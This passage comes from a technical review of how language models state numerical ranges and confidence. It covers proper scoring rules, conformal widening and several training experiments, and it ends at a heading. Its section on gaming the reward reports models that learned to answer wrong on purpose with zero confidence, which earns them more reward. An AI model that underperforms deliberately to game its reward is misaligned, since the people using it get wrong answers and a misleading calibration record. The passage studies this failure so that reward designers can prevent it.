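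In their setting, the answer is a weighted sum of several normally distributed inputs plus random noise, and the fitted formula has the correct form. Let τ be the level of an upper bound, such as 0.90 for a bound that the truth should stay below 90% of the time. With d parameters and n examples, and d much smaller than n,

actual coverage ≈ τ − (τ − ½) × d/n

With ten examples per parameter, the truth falls below a 90% upper bound about 0.90 − 0.40 × 0.1 = 86% of the time. The shortfall is larger for a 90% range, which needs a 95% upper bound and a matching lower bound. The truth falls below the 95% upper bound about 0.95 − 0.45 × 0.1 = 90.5% of the time, so it exceeds that bound about 9.5% of the time instead of 5%. The lower bound fails equally often, so the range contains the truth only about 81% of the time. With twenty examples per parameter, the range would contain the truth about 85.5%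 of the time.

The main cause is error in the estimated weights, which puts the bound too low for some inputs and too high for others. Values become rarer further into the tail, so lowering the bound loses more coverage than raising it by the same amount gains. For a standard normal distribution, the correct 95% bound is 1.645. If the bound is 0.5 too low half the time and 0.5 too high the other half, coverage is 87% when it is too low and 98% when it is too high, for an average of 93%.

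A similar shortfall occurs when a statistician ignores sampling error. Suppose she takes ten measurements from a normal distribution and forecasts the next one with a range of 1.645 sample standard deviations either side of the sample mean. She is treating both estimates as exact, so the range contains the next value only about 85% of the time, rather than 90%. A standard formula corrects this by making the range about 17% wider. In quantile regression, the training score doesn't show that the bounds need a correction, because they were fitted to the same examples used to score them.

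Training on a proper score can teach a model to allow for sampling error if the score is computed on outcomes the model has not yet seen. In *The Simulacrum*, Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026) trained neural networks on a huge number of short simulated time series to forecast upper bounds for future values, using the pinball loss to score each bound against the value that followed. The networks' 95% bounds had the right coverage on average, while standard methods that treated the estimated parameters as exact had too little. With so many series, the networks could learn how much margin to allow for a short history. Training can therefore teach a model to allow for missing information about each question, but it needs many questions.

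Large models trained on small datasets are especially at risk of falling short of their stated coverage. Bai and colleagues fitted 90% upper bounds to six real datasets, including bicycle rentals and medical spending. Simple linear formulas had coverage of 89% to 90%. Small neural networks ranged from 76% to 89%, and larger ones from 63% to 88%. Training only the last layer of the larger networks brought coverage back to between 88% and 90%.

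They also proved that in a linear model with far more parameters than examples, coverage can fall to about 50% whatever level the developer asks for. The fitted bound then passes through every training answer, and a new answer is as likely to fall above it as below.

Having billions of parameters doesn't necessarily give a language model this problem. The formula applies only when there are more examples than parameters, and the results for the last layer suggest that the total number of parameters is a poor guide. Repeating the same questions in training is a more direct danger. Once a model has memorised an answer, the best range for that question has zero width, and the model may learn to give narrow ranges for new questions too.

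### When a good score implies calibration

No real model reaches the best possible score, since that would require knowing the true probability of everything. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that yes-or-no forecasts can be calibrated without reaching it. The forecasts need only meet a weaker condition, that no adjustment based on the stated probabilities alone would improve the expected score. Nakkiran and colleagues later applied this condition to language models.

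For example, suppose a model assigns every answer a 90% chance of being right, but only 80% of its answers are right. Its average Brier score is 0.17. Replacing 90% with 80% would improve the score to 0.16, so the model fails the condition. It would pass if it assigned 80% to every answer.

Błasiok and colleagues also proved a version for models that are only approximately calibrated. For the Brier score,

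(calibration error)² ≤ possible improvement ≤ 2 × calibration error

The possible improvement is the most that a smooth adjustment of the stated probabilities could improve the score. The calibration error is the largest weighted average gap between outcomes and forecasts, over all weights between −1 and 1 that vary smoothly with the forecast. In the example, the error is 0.1 and the possible improvement is 0.01, the smallest the formula allows for that error, so, as with ranges, a noticeable error may lower the score only slightly. To guarantee a calibration error of at most 0.01, a developer would have to show that no smooth adjustment could improve the score by more than 0.0001.

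Minimising a proper score does not always satisfy the condition. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of a "yes". The "no" cases are spread evenly from −3 to 1 on some measurement, and the "yes" cases from −1 to 3. The true probability of a "yes" is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. An S-shaped curve can't follow these steps, so the best-scoring curve gives varying probabilities between −1 and 1, where the true probability is always one half. Logistic regression can also forecast 50% for every case, which would be perfectly calibrated but has a worse score.

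A large neural network can avoid this problem because a few extra layers are enough to make almost any smooth adjustment, so training will probably find the useful ones. This informal argument depends on the score for new cases, not for the training examples. Błasiok and colleagues use the gap between the two scores to explain why some earlier image classifiers were badly calibrated. Their developers trained them to fit small datasets exactly, so a good training score was a poor guide to the score on new images. Recent models learn from so much data that the two scores are nearly the same.

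The proof covers only yes-or-no outcomes, but the slope of the interval score gives a similar condition for ranges. If moving every upper bound by the same amount would not improve the average score, the truth exceeds the upper bound on exactly 5% of questions. Developers can test this by shifting or stretching a trained model's ranges on new questions. If that clearly improves the score, training has left some error that a simple adjustment could remove.

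### Calibration on average and within each kind of question

That test can miss errors that offset one another. Suppose a model's 90% ranges contain the truth on 98% of geography questions and 82% of finance questions. With equal numbers of each, average coverage is 90%. If the misses are also split evenly above and below the ranges, shifting all the bounds together would not improve the score, but narrowing the geography ranges and widening the finance ranges would.

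To be calibrated within each subject, a model has to satisfy the condition for each subject separately. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) states this requirement for quantiles. The average slope of the pinball loss equals the difference between actual and intended coverage, so the method checks that this average is close to zero within every group on a chosen list. It does not guarantee calibration within groups that are not on the list.

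Training on the interval score rewards a model for adjusting its intervals to each subject, but the reward can be tiny. If 5% of the questions are about finance and coverage on them is 84% instead of 90%, the average score is less than 0.2% worse, assuming that finance questions are about as uncertain as the rest.

Such errors persisted in the networks that Montero-Manso and Scharth trained on simulated series, in which each value depended on the previous five. The networks' 95% upper bounds had the right coverage on average, but coverage was systematically too high or too low depending on how strongly each value depended on the one just before it. Montero-Manso and Scharth then simulated many series from each process, measured coverage separately for each process, and added a penalty for departures from 95%. This almost removed the error, with a negligible loss of accuracy. The method needs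 repeated outcomes from the same process, which a simulation can supply. A question about the population of Spain has only one outcome, so developers would have to group it with other questions and hope that they are similar enough.

Good coverage on single forecasts also doesn't guarantee good coverage on several at once. When Montero-Manso and Scharth set a target of 95% coverage for a series' whole future path, ranges designed for one date at a time contained the entire path only about 75.5% of the time.

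The questions may also change after training. A model may have learned the right width for one period or subject, but its score doesn't show how uncertain the next one will be. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this with data on language models in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used the pinball loss to fit a curve that 98% of models' benchmark scores should fall below, given the computing power used in pretraining, then checked it against models released in the following months.

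On four of six benchmarks, coverage for the newer models stayed within 2 percentage points of the 98% target. A 2-point shortfall, to 96%, would still mean twice as many scores above the curve as intended. On difficult mathematics problems, too many of the newer models exceeded the curve in the earliest comparison, because training methods had improved. Zhang and colleagues recommend refitting the curve when this happens.

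Conformal widening has the same limitation. Epstein and colleagues note that its guarantee requires the new questions to be exchangeable with those used to measure the correction, meaning that the order of the questions must not matter. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average over all questions.

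## Experiments that correct models' numerical ranges by training or by widening

Developers can correct a model's ranges by training it on questions with known answers, or by using those questions to measure how much to widen its ranges without changing the model. Widening can raise average coverage to the stated level even if the model can't distinguish its good estimates from its bad ones. Training could also teach the model to give wide ranges only where its estimates are poor, which would improve the interval score as well as coverage.

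### Rewarding several answers as a set

Park and colleagues' Distribution-Aware Reward, published in May 2026, is for models that answer with a single number. The model answers each question 12 times, and the reward for each answer is how much worse the whole set's CRPS would be without it. In the earlier example, where the truth is 5 and the answers are 3, 4 and 8, the reward is 0.11 for the 3 and 0.36 for each of the other two.

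The training algorithm, GRPO, then makes answers with an above-average reward for the question more likely and the rest less likely.

| Answer | Squared-error reward | Difference from average | Distribution-Aware Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | +0.67 | 0.11 | −0.17 |
| 4 | −1 | +3.67 | 0.36 | +0.08 |
| 8 | −9 | −4.33 | 0.36 | +0.08 |

Squared error discourages only the 8, while the Distribution-Aware Reward discourages only the 3, because the 4 is closer to the truth on the same side.

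Park and colleagues tested the reward by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, to predict the running time of programs for graphics chips, the memory use of Python programs, and three chemical properties of molecules. For comparison, they trained the model with a squared-error reward and by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce the correct numbers. They had the model answer each test question 32 times and used the average of its answers as the estimate and their spread as the uncertainty.

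Across the five datasets, the coverage of 90% ranges differed from 90% by an average of 15 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, 42 with the squared-error reward and 3 with the Distribution-Aware Reward. Coverage can exceed 90% by at most 10 points, so the two larger gaps must come mostly from coverage below 90%. The Distribution-Aware Reward also made the estimates more accurate. For example, the typical error in predicting how readily a molecule dissolves in fat was 0.78, compared with 0.82 after supervised fine-tuning.

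However, before measuring coverage, Park and colleagues multiplied the spread of every method's answers by a factor fitted to known errors. The 3-point gap therefore reflects both the training and this rescaling.

### How narrow the answers were before rescaling

The paper reports the original spreads, which were far too small before rescaling. The table compares them with the typical error of the estimates for the three chemical properties. The paper doesn't report coverage without rescaling, so the last three columns give rough calculations of it, assuming that errors follow a normal distribution and that a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the estimate.

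| Property | Typical error, new reward | Standard deviation of answers, new reward | Implied coverage, supervised fine-tuning | Implied coverage, squared error | Implied coverage, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility in water | 0.871 | 0.255 | 25% | 23% | 37% |
| Energy of dissolving in water | 2.360 | 0.311 | 15% | 9% | 17% |
| Tendency to dissolve in fat | 0.776 | 0.128 | 34% | 9% | 21% |

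True coverage was probably somewhat higher, because a few large errors can inflate the typical error. But the errors were three to eight times as large as the spread of the model's answers, so ranges taken directly from those answers would have missed the true value most of the time. For the third property, the new reward even left less spread than supervised fine-tuning did.

Park and colleagues also recorded how often the truth lay between the lowest and highest of a question's 12 answers. On the running-time dataset, this share rose from 37.7% to 53.6% under the new reward. If the answers and the truth came from the same distribution, the share would be 11/13, or 85%, by the formula for the coverage of a range based on a few remembered cases.

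The slight bias in their version of the CRPS is too small to explain such narrow answers. A more likely cause is that each training question has one fixed answer, and the model gets the best CRPS when all 12 of its answers match it. On the programming datasets, 300 steps of 256 questions would cover the 6,000 training questions about 13 times, so the model may have memorised them. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their reward isn't meant to preserve uncertainty once the model has learned the answers. They also kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, which caused overconfidence in Bereket and Leskovec's gene experiments, but did not test whether it did so here.

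The three methods can still be compared because all three received the same kind of rescaling, which multiplies every spread by one factor. This can correct the average width, but it can't change which questions get the widest ranges. The spread of the answers followed the size of the errors more closely with the new reward than with either alternative, so it better indicated which estimates were poor. Most of the missing width came from the rescaling.

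The squared-error model's answers had almost no spread to rescale. On the memory dataset, they typically varied by 0.002 bytes, while the model's average error was about 29,800 bytes. Multiplying a range of zero width by any factor doesn't widen it, which probably explains much of the 42-point gap.

The new reward had the best CRPS on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, running time, it scored 0.34 and supervised fine-tuning did better with 0.31. The new reward's estimates there were more accurate, but its answers had only about a third of the spread, so a few large misses worsened its score considerably. Park and colleagues point out that the new reward scores slightly better than fine-tuning if the worst 2% of cases are left out. But those cases belong in the comparison, because a wide distribution is meant to allow for rare large misses.

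Encouraging varied answers did not work as well as the new reward. Adding a bonus for variance to the squared-error reward reduced the typical error on the fat-solubility task from 0.822 to 0.807, compared with 0.776 for the new reward. A bonus for more random wording slightly increased the error. Letting the model reason before answering made its predictions of water solubility less accurate and less varied, although Park and colleagues tried this on only one dataset.

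### Rewarding probabilities for a set of bins

A model can also express its uncertainty in a single answer by assigning probabilities to bins, as Haran and colleagues asked people to do. Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Forecasters*, trained a model to do this for the speed of kernels, the small programs that carry out AI's basic calculations on graphics chips. Developers looking for faster kernels may have to compile and time thousands of candidates. If the model's probabilities showed which forecasts were reliable, developers could skip many of these measurements.

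Khan and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with three rewards. The model read a reference kernel and a new one, then gave probabilities for eight bins, from much slower than the reference to more than four times as fast. The simplest reward was one point if the most probable bin was correct. The other two kept this point and added either a Brier score or a CRPS for the eight probabilities. The point doesn't discourage honesty, because a forecaster who reports her true probabilities gives the most to the likeliest bin, which is also the best way to earn the point.

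They tested the model on 480 new kernels. Calibration error here refers to the model's confidence in its most probable bin.

| Reward | Calibration error | Average error in forecast speed (multiples of the reference speed) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.441 | 0.643 |
| Correct bin | 0.410 | 0.761 |
| Correct bin and CRPS | 0.416 | 0.743 |
| Correct bin and Brier score | 0.335 | 0.773 |

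The Brier score helped most, but the model remained badly calibrated. Some of this error may come from the test, because Khan and colleagues spread the test kernels almost evenly over the eight bins, while the training kernels came from separate searches and were not balanced in the same way. A model that had learned how often each bin occurred in training would have been wrong about how often it occurred in the test.

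Khan and colleagues were surprised by the weak result for the CRPS because, unlike the Brier score, it gives credit for being close. The size of the penalties may explain this result. A model that puts all its probability one bin away from the truth loses a full point under their Brier score but only a seventh of a point under their CRPS. Getting the bin right earned one point in both cases, so the CRPS had much less influence on training. A fairer comparison would give the two scores similar weight.

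Khan and colleagues also checked whether the model made smaller errors when it was more confident. Their measure is 0 if errors shrink steadily as confidence rises and 1 if they grow steadily. It was 0.22 before training, 0.52 after training on the correct bin alone, and 0.05 after training with the Brier score. The fall to 0.05 is better evidence that the model learned when to be unsure than the fall in calibration error is, because a uniform drop in confidence could also reduce calibration error. Khan and colleagues did not calculate ranges from the bins, so the effect on coverage is unknown.

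### Teaching models to sample from a known distribution

Developers who build a range from a model's repeated answers assume that the model can give different answers with the right frequencies. Language models are often bad at this, even when the prompt specifies the distribution. For example, a model asked for a random number from 1 to 10 may choose the same few numbers most of the time. The spread of such a model's answers is a poor guide to its uncertainty.

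In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by fine-tuning 12 open models with 0.6 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each training prompt asked for one random number from a named distribution, such as a normal distribution with a given mean and standard deviation. They compared two methods.

Soft targets specify the probability that each possible next token should have. Suppose the prompt asks for a whole number from 1 to 12, all equally likely, and each digit is one token. Four of the twelve numbers begin with 1, so the first token should be 1 with probability one third. After a 1, the number should stop there or continue with 0, 1 or 2, each with probability one quarter.

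With hard targets, the model learned to reproduce numbers drawn at random from the distribution. Each draw contains much less information than the full set of probabilities, so this method used about ten times as many training updates.

Baldelli and colleagues trained the models on 24 types of distribution and tested them on 12 others, including one with four separate peaks, which was unlike any in the training set. They drew 1,000 answers to each test prompt and measured how far the answers were from the requested distribution, relative to its width. Both methods typically reduced this error by a factor of two to four.

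Training did more than make the models' answers more varied. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of tokens more random, also increases variety without training. Baldelli and colleagues gave the untrained models an unfair advantage by choosing the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, but only the smallest untrained model beat its trained versions.

Some of the benefit carried over to requests with no stated distribution. Training with soft targets raised the share of distinct answers from 6% to 40% when the researchers asked Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, for things such as a random city or animal 100 times each. But arithmetic got worse, and most models' average score on five general tests fell. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on short answers without reasoning made the models reason less.

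They treat sampling accurately from a given distribution as a separate skill from estimating uncertainty. A model may sample perfectly from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 but still be unable to estimate how uncertain it should be about the population of Spain. Better sampling would make the spread of a model's answers match its beliefs, which would help only if those beliefs were already about right.

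Reinforcement learning can also train models to sample, but rewarding individual answers raises the problem that Park and colleagues faced. *Sample What You Say* (2026) explains that every value the distribution allows is a valid answer, so an answer can't be judged right or wrong on its own. A useful reward has to depend on whether the model gives each answer too often or too rarely.

### Rewarding the stated range itself

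No published experiment appears to have trained a language model by scoring its stated ranges with the interval score. Training this way would be the most direct use of the theory, and software could score each range separately.

Some related methods train a model to produce quantiles without writing them as text. *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* (2025) replaces the layer that chooses the next token with one that outputs several quantiles, and trains the model with the pinball loss. If the quantiles were the 5% and 95% points, this would be equivalent to training on the interval score. But a model changed this way can't state a range in conversation or explain its reasons.

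Park and colleagues included a similar method in their comparison. On the fat-solubility task, its typical error was 0.920, compared with 0.776 for their own reward. They reported accuracy but not coverage, so the comparison doesn't show which method produced better ranges.

*Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) includes the interval score in a reward, but for a model that reads tables of data instead of text. The score is one of six parts of the reward. Others separately address the range's width, its coverage, and misses above and below it.

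Adding such parts can change which range is best. If a developer adds a second penalty equal to the width of the range, raising the upper bound by one unit adds two points to the total width penalty instead of one. At the 90% level, raising the bound is then worthwhile only if the truth has more than a 10% chance of exceeding it. The same applies to lowering the lower bound, so the best range would contain the truth only 80% of the time. A separate reward for coverage could offset this, but the developer would have to find the right balance by trial and error.

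### How conformal widening works

Conformal widening requires no change to the model. The developer asks for ranges on a set of calibration questions with known answers, measures how far the truth falls outside each range, and uses those distances to decide how much to widen new ranges. For a range from l to u and a true value x, the distance is

s = max(l − x, x − u)

This is positive if the range misses and negative if the truth lies inside. With n calibration questions, the developer puts the distances in order from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

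k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

The developer then extends every new range by this distance at both ends. If the model's ranges were too wide, the distance can be negative, which narrows the new ranges.

Suppose a model gives 90% ranges for nine calibration questions. Six contain the truth, and the others miss it by 2, 5 and 8 units. Here k is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the developer uses the largest distance, which is 8. A new range from 10 to 20 becomes 2 to 28.

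This works because, if the new question is exchangeable with the nine others, each of the ten is equally likely to have the largest distance. There is therefore a 90% chance that the new question's distance is not the largest, in which case the wider range contains the truth. This holds regardless of how the model produced its ranges or how bad they were.

This method needs at least 9 questions for a 90% range, 19 for a 95% range and 99 for a 99% range. With only eight questions, the formula for a 90% range would require the ninth-smallest of eight distances, which doesn't exist.

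### Results on estimation questions and obscure statistics

Epstein and colleagues found that this procedure improved both the interval score and coverage on FermiEval for each of the three commercial models. The table gives the averages.

| Stated level | Average interval score before | Average interval score after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25% |
| 95% | 59.5 | 43.0 | 28% |
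| 99% | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59% |

The improvement is largest at the 99% level because the score penalizes misses ten times as heavily there as at the 90% level. The paper's abstract gives a reduction of 54%, which matches GPT-4o mini's fall from 238 to 109. GPT-4o mini's widened ranges also scored better at all three levels than ranges built from its token probabilities.

The improved ranges were very wide. GPT-4o mini's score at the 90% level fell by 7.1 points, which lets us estimate the smallest possible value of q, the amount added to each end of a range. The extra width raises the score by 2q points on every question. Widening also lowers the score by at most 20q points on each of the 37% of questions that the original ranges missed, or 7.4q averaged over all questions. The net drop is therefore at most 5.4q, so q must be at least 1.3. Because all the bounds and answers are whole powers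 of ten, q must be a whole number, and so at least 2.

For the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, a range of 1 trillion to 100 trillion would therefore widen to at least 10 billion to 10 quadrillion. The wider ranges score better on average because the model's misses were so large, but a reader would learn little from them.

In their study of obscure statistics, Hobor and colleagues stretched each range in proportion to its width, because some answers were percentages and others ran into the thousands. They divided the error of each calibration estimate by the width of the stated range, took the appropriate ratio q from the ordered list, and calculated

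new range = estimate ± q × stated width

This raised coverage from between 9% and 44% to nearly 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and dataset.

The ratio, q, was typically between 2 and 5. The formula sets each end of the new range q times the original width away from the estimate, so the ranges became four to ten times as wide, not two to five times as Hobor and colleagues describe. Suppose a model estimates that 18% of Americans have a health condition and gives a range of 15% to 21%. With q equal to 3, the new range is 0% to 36%. This would still miss a true figure of 40%, which was about the median in the health survey they used.

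Hobor and colleagues also used small calibration sets, calculating the ratio for each combination from 30% of at most 100 answers. With 30 calibration answers at the 95% level, the rule always picks the largest ratio, so one unusually bad estimate can determine the width of every range. They recommend at least 15 calibration answers, but the rule requires at least 19 at that level. They did not calculate interval scores, so it's unclear whether the stretched ranges were better overall or merely wide enough.

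### Why correct average coverage is not enough

Conformal widening guarantees coverage only on average. Suppose half the questions a model answers are easy, and the errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of 1, while half are hard, with a standard deviation of 10. If the model gives equally wide ranges for both, adding a fixed amount to every range keeps them equally wide. To reach 90% coverage overall, every range has to extend 12.8 units either side of the estimate. These ranges contain the truth on virtually all the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones.

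A model that could tell easy questions from hard ones would use 1.6 units for the easy ones and 16.4 for the hard ones. Its coverage would also be 90%, but its average interval score would be 22.7, compared with 35.1 for the uniform ranges. Uniform widening cannot produce this improvement because it does not distinguish between easy and hard questions.

Multiplying every range by the same factor works better if the model already gives wider ranges where it knows less. If it gave ranges of ±0.5 units for the easy questions and ±5 for the hard ones, multiplying both by 3.3 would be almost exactly right. But if the widths were unrelated to the errors, multiplying them would exaggerate meaningless differences.

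*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses a more flexible version for reward models, which score other models' answers during training. The reward model predicts a series of quantiles, and the procedure widens a range by adding the gaps between neighbouring quantiles. When the predictions are lopsided, the range can extend further on one side. The method then gives less weight to answers with wide ranges. This makes sense only if a wide range means that the answer's score is unreliable, which correct coverage on average doesn't guarantee.

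The calibration questions must also resemble the new ones. An amount of widening calculated on FermiEval, where ranges are in powers of ten, would make no sense for percentages. Hobor and colleagues warn that even within one dataset, their correction may fail for smaller groups. The American health survey shows how this could happen, since the models did much worse on common conditions than on rare ones. A developer could calculate a separate amount of widening for each group, but would need enough known answers in every group.

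### Whether training or widening helps more

If the only goal is to correct average coverage, widening needs just a few dozen questions with known answers and almost no computing, much less than training requires. Park and colleagues trained on 6,000 questions for each programming task, with each training run taking one to two days on four high-end graphics chips, and the resulting ranges still needed widening.

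Training has an advantage over widening if it helps a model separate good estimates from bad ones. The best evidence for this is that spread matched error more closely in Park and colleagues' experiment, as confidence did in Khan and colleagues'. But neither experiment involved ranges that a model stated, and each model learned one narrow type of prediction. Baldelli and colleagues' training carried over to new distributions, but it taught models to reproduce uncertainty described in the prompt, not to judge their own.

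The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing training on a proper score with an external correction, using the same model, data and amount of computing. For ranges, a good test would widen the trained and untrained models' ranges to the same coverage on new questions, then compare their interval scores. With coverage equal, a better score could only come from more accurate estimates or from widths that better matched the errors. Comparing the two models' errors separately would show how much of the improvement came from each source.

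Developers can also train a model and then widen its ranges, as Park and colleagues did, but they should use new questions to measure how much widening is needed. A trained model's errors are usually smaller on its training questions than on new ones, so ranges widened to fit the training questions would still be too narrow.

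## Experiments that train models to state the probability of being right

In most experiments that train language models on a proper score, the model gives a single probability, not a range. It either answers a question and gives the probability that its answer is right, or forecasts the chance of an event. This is closer to interval evaluation than to interval production, and people are better at evaluation. The training could still improve ranges if a model that learns to assign lower probabilities to its answers also learns to widen its bounds.

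### A reward for both correctness and confidence

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which ignores confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier score from this reward. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

reward = z − (q − z)²

A right answer given with 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong answer given with the same confidence earns −0.64.

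A model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence, but under this reward that never pays. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, because the Brier score is proper. The expected reward is then

p − p(1 − p) = p²

A deliberately wrong answer earns 0, which is less than p² for any answer that might be right. Since p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

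With the log score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose. Damani and colleagues' proof therefore requires a bounded score, meaning one with a maximum penalty. A developer can give such a score a small enough weight that a right answer is always worth attempting. With the log score, the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero, so at any weight the model does better not to attempt some unlikely answers.

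### How models game the reward

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards prevent this kind of cheating. They assume the reward is proper, and that higher confidence raises the reward for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones. The only other condition is that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is close to zero.

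Damani and colleagues' reward just passes this test, because a right answer and a wrong answer both earn 0 when the model states a 0% chance of being right. If a developer doubles the weight of the Brier score, the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one still earns 0. A model whose chance of being right is below 50% then earns more on average by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% than by answering honestly. With the log score at full weight, the threshold is about 65%.

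Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on three small open models. The table shows the accuracy of one, Qwen 2.5 3B, after training on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed two paragraphs at random from each question, so the model sometimes lacked the facts it needed.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
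|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Both unsafe combinations reduced accuracy most, in relative terms, on hard questions, where the theory predicts that cheating is most often rewarded. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. A developer who looked only at calibration would miss the problem, because a model that always answers wrongly with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated.

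Cheating did not always appear when the theory allowed it. On one set of mathematics problems, doubling the weight of the Brier score reduced accuracy to almost zero, but on an easier set it made hardly any difference. The log score was also harmless at about a fifth of its full weight, where cheating increases the expected reward only for answers with roughly a 1% chance or less of being right.

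A reward that prevents cheating can still lead a model to be overconfident or underconfident. The Brier score penalises a stated probability that is 10 percentage points too high as much as one that is 10 points too low. Tan and colleagues designed other proper rewards that penalise one of these errors less than the other, and in most tests the models' average confidence shifted in the expected direction. But the reward that penalised overconfidence most heavily also reduced accuracy on easy problems in the harder mathematics set from 53% to 33%, even though it gave the model no reason to cheat.

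### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. In a separate experiment, they trained the same model on 15,000 mathematics problems. They tested each trained model on new questions of the same kind and on other subjects, such as trivia and science.

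| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy, familiar | Calibration error, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (before training) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | None (before training) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
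| Mathematics | Correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Correctness and Brier score | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Training with the Brier score greatly improved calibration on familiar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, it roughly halved the calibration error, but confidence still differed from accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on average. When asked the same unfamiliar question several times, the model sometimes gave contradictory answers with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

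Most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from a general drop in confidence. After training on correctness alone, the model's Brier score was 0.37, the same as its error rate, which is what a model would get by claiming 100% confidence every time. If it had claimed 63%, its actual accuracy, every time, it would have scored 0.23. The model trained with the Brier score got 0.21, only slightly better. It did learn something about which answers to doubt. A randomly chosen right answer had a 69% chance of getting more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, compared with 54% before training and 50% after training on correctness alone.

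The new prompt also told the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but this instruction explains little of the improvement. Damani and colleagues gave the same instruction to the model trained on correctness alone, and its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even when they left the analysis out.

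*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) extended this reward by also asking the model how confident it was in its reasoning. The new reward penalised high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer and, when the answer was right, any gap between confidence in the reasoning and confidence in the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics, this reduced the calibration error from 0.22 to 0.18 on familiar tests and from 0.20 to 0.16 on unfamiliar ones. It also recovered most of the accuracy that the model had lost under the original reward in this experiment.

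Together, the two penalties encourage slight underconfidence. If each had the same weight as the Brier score, the best confidence to state for an answer with a 50% chance of being right would be 40%. But this probably isn't why calibration improved, because the penalty for wrong answers worked about as well on its own, without encouraging underconfidence.

### Training on every confidence value at once

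Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model gives. If a model says 90% or more in every rollout for a question, training has no example of low confidence to reinforce. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that confidence stayed concentrated on a few high values during training with Damani and colleagues' reward. In tests of two related methods, a supervised warm-up roughly doubled the number of different confidence values per question and improved the Brier score without reducing accuracy.

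Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid the problem by using supervised training throughout. The model answers a question and is about to state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Instead of sampling one number, the method takes the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each number i, and calculates the average Brier score over all of them:

loss = Σ qᵢ × (z − i/100)²

Suppose the answer is wrong, and the model has a 60% chance of saying 90 and a 40% chance of saying 50. The loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.59. Training lowers the loss by moving probability towards smaller numbers, including ones the model would almost never have said. Li and colleagues proved that, on average, the loss is lowest when the model always states the number closest to its true chance of being right. The loss treats the answer as fixed, so it doesn't reward deliberate mistakes.

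Training three open models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions took four minutes on four GPUs. The tests on unfamiliar datasets covered mathematics, trivia, common misconceptions and multi-step reasoning.

| Model | Familiar, before | Familiar, after | Unfamiliar, before | Unfamiliar, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

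The calibration error fell much less for Qwen than for the other two models, even on familiar questions, so a proper loss doesn't guarantee good calibration in practice.

The training also carried over to other ways of expressing confidence. Li and colleagues trained the models on percentages, then asked them to rate their confidence as high, medium or low. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than the untrained models' ratings did. The trained Llama model also judged answers from GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model. Its calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own confidence.

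### Five scoring rules for forecasts of events

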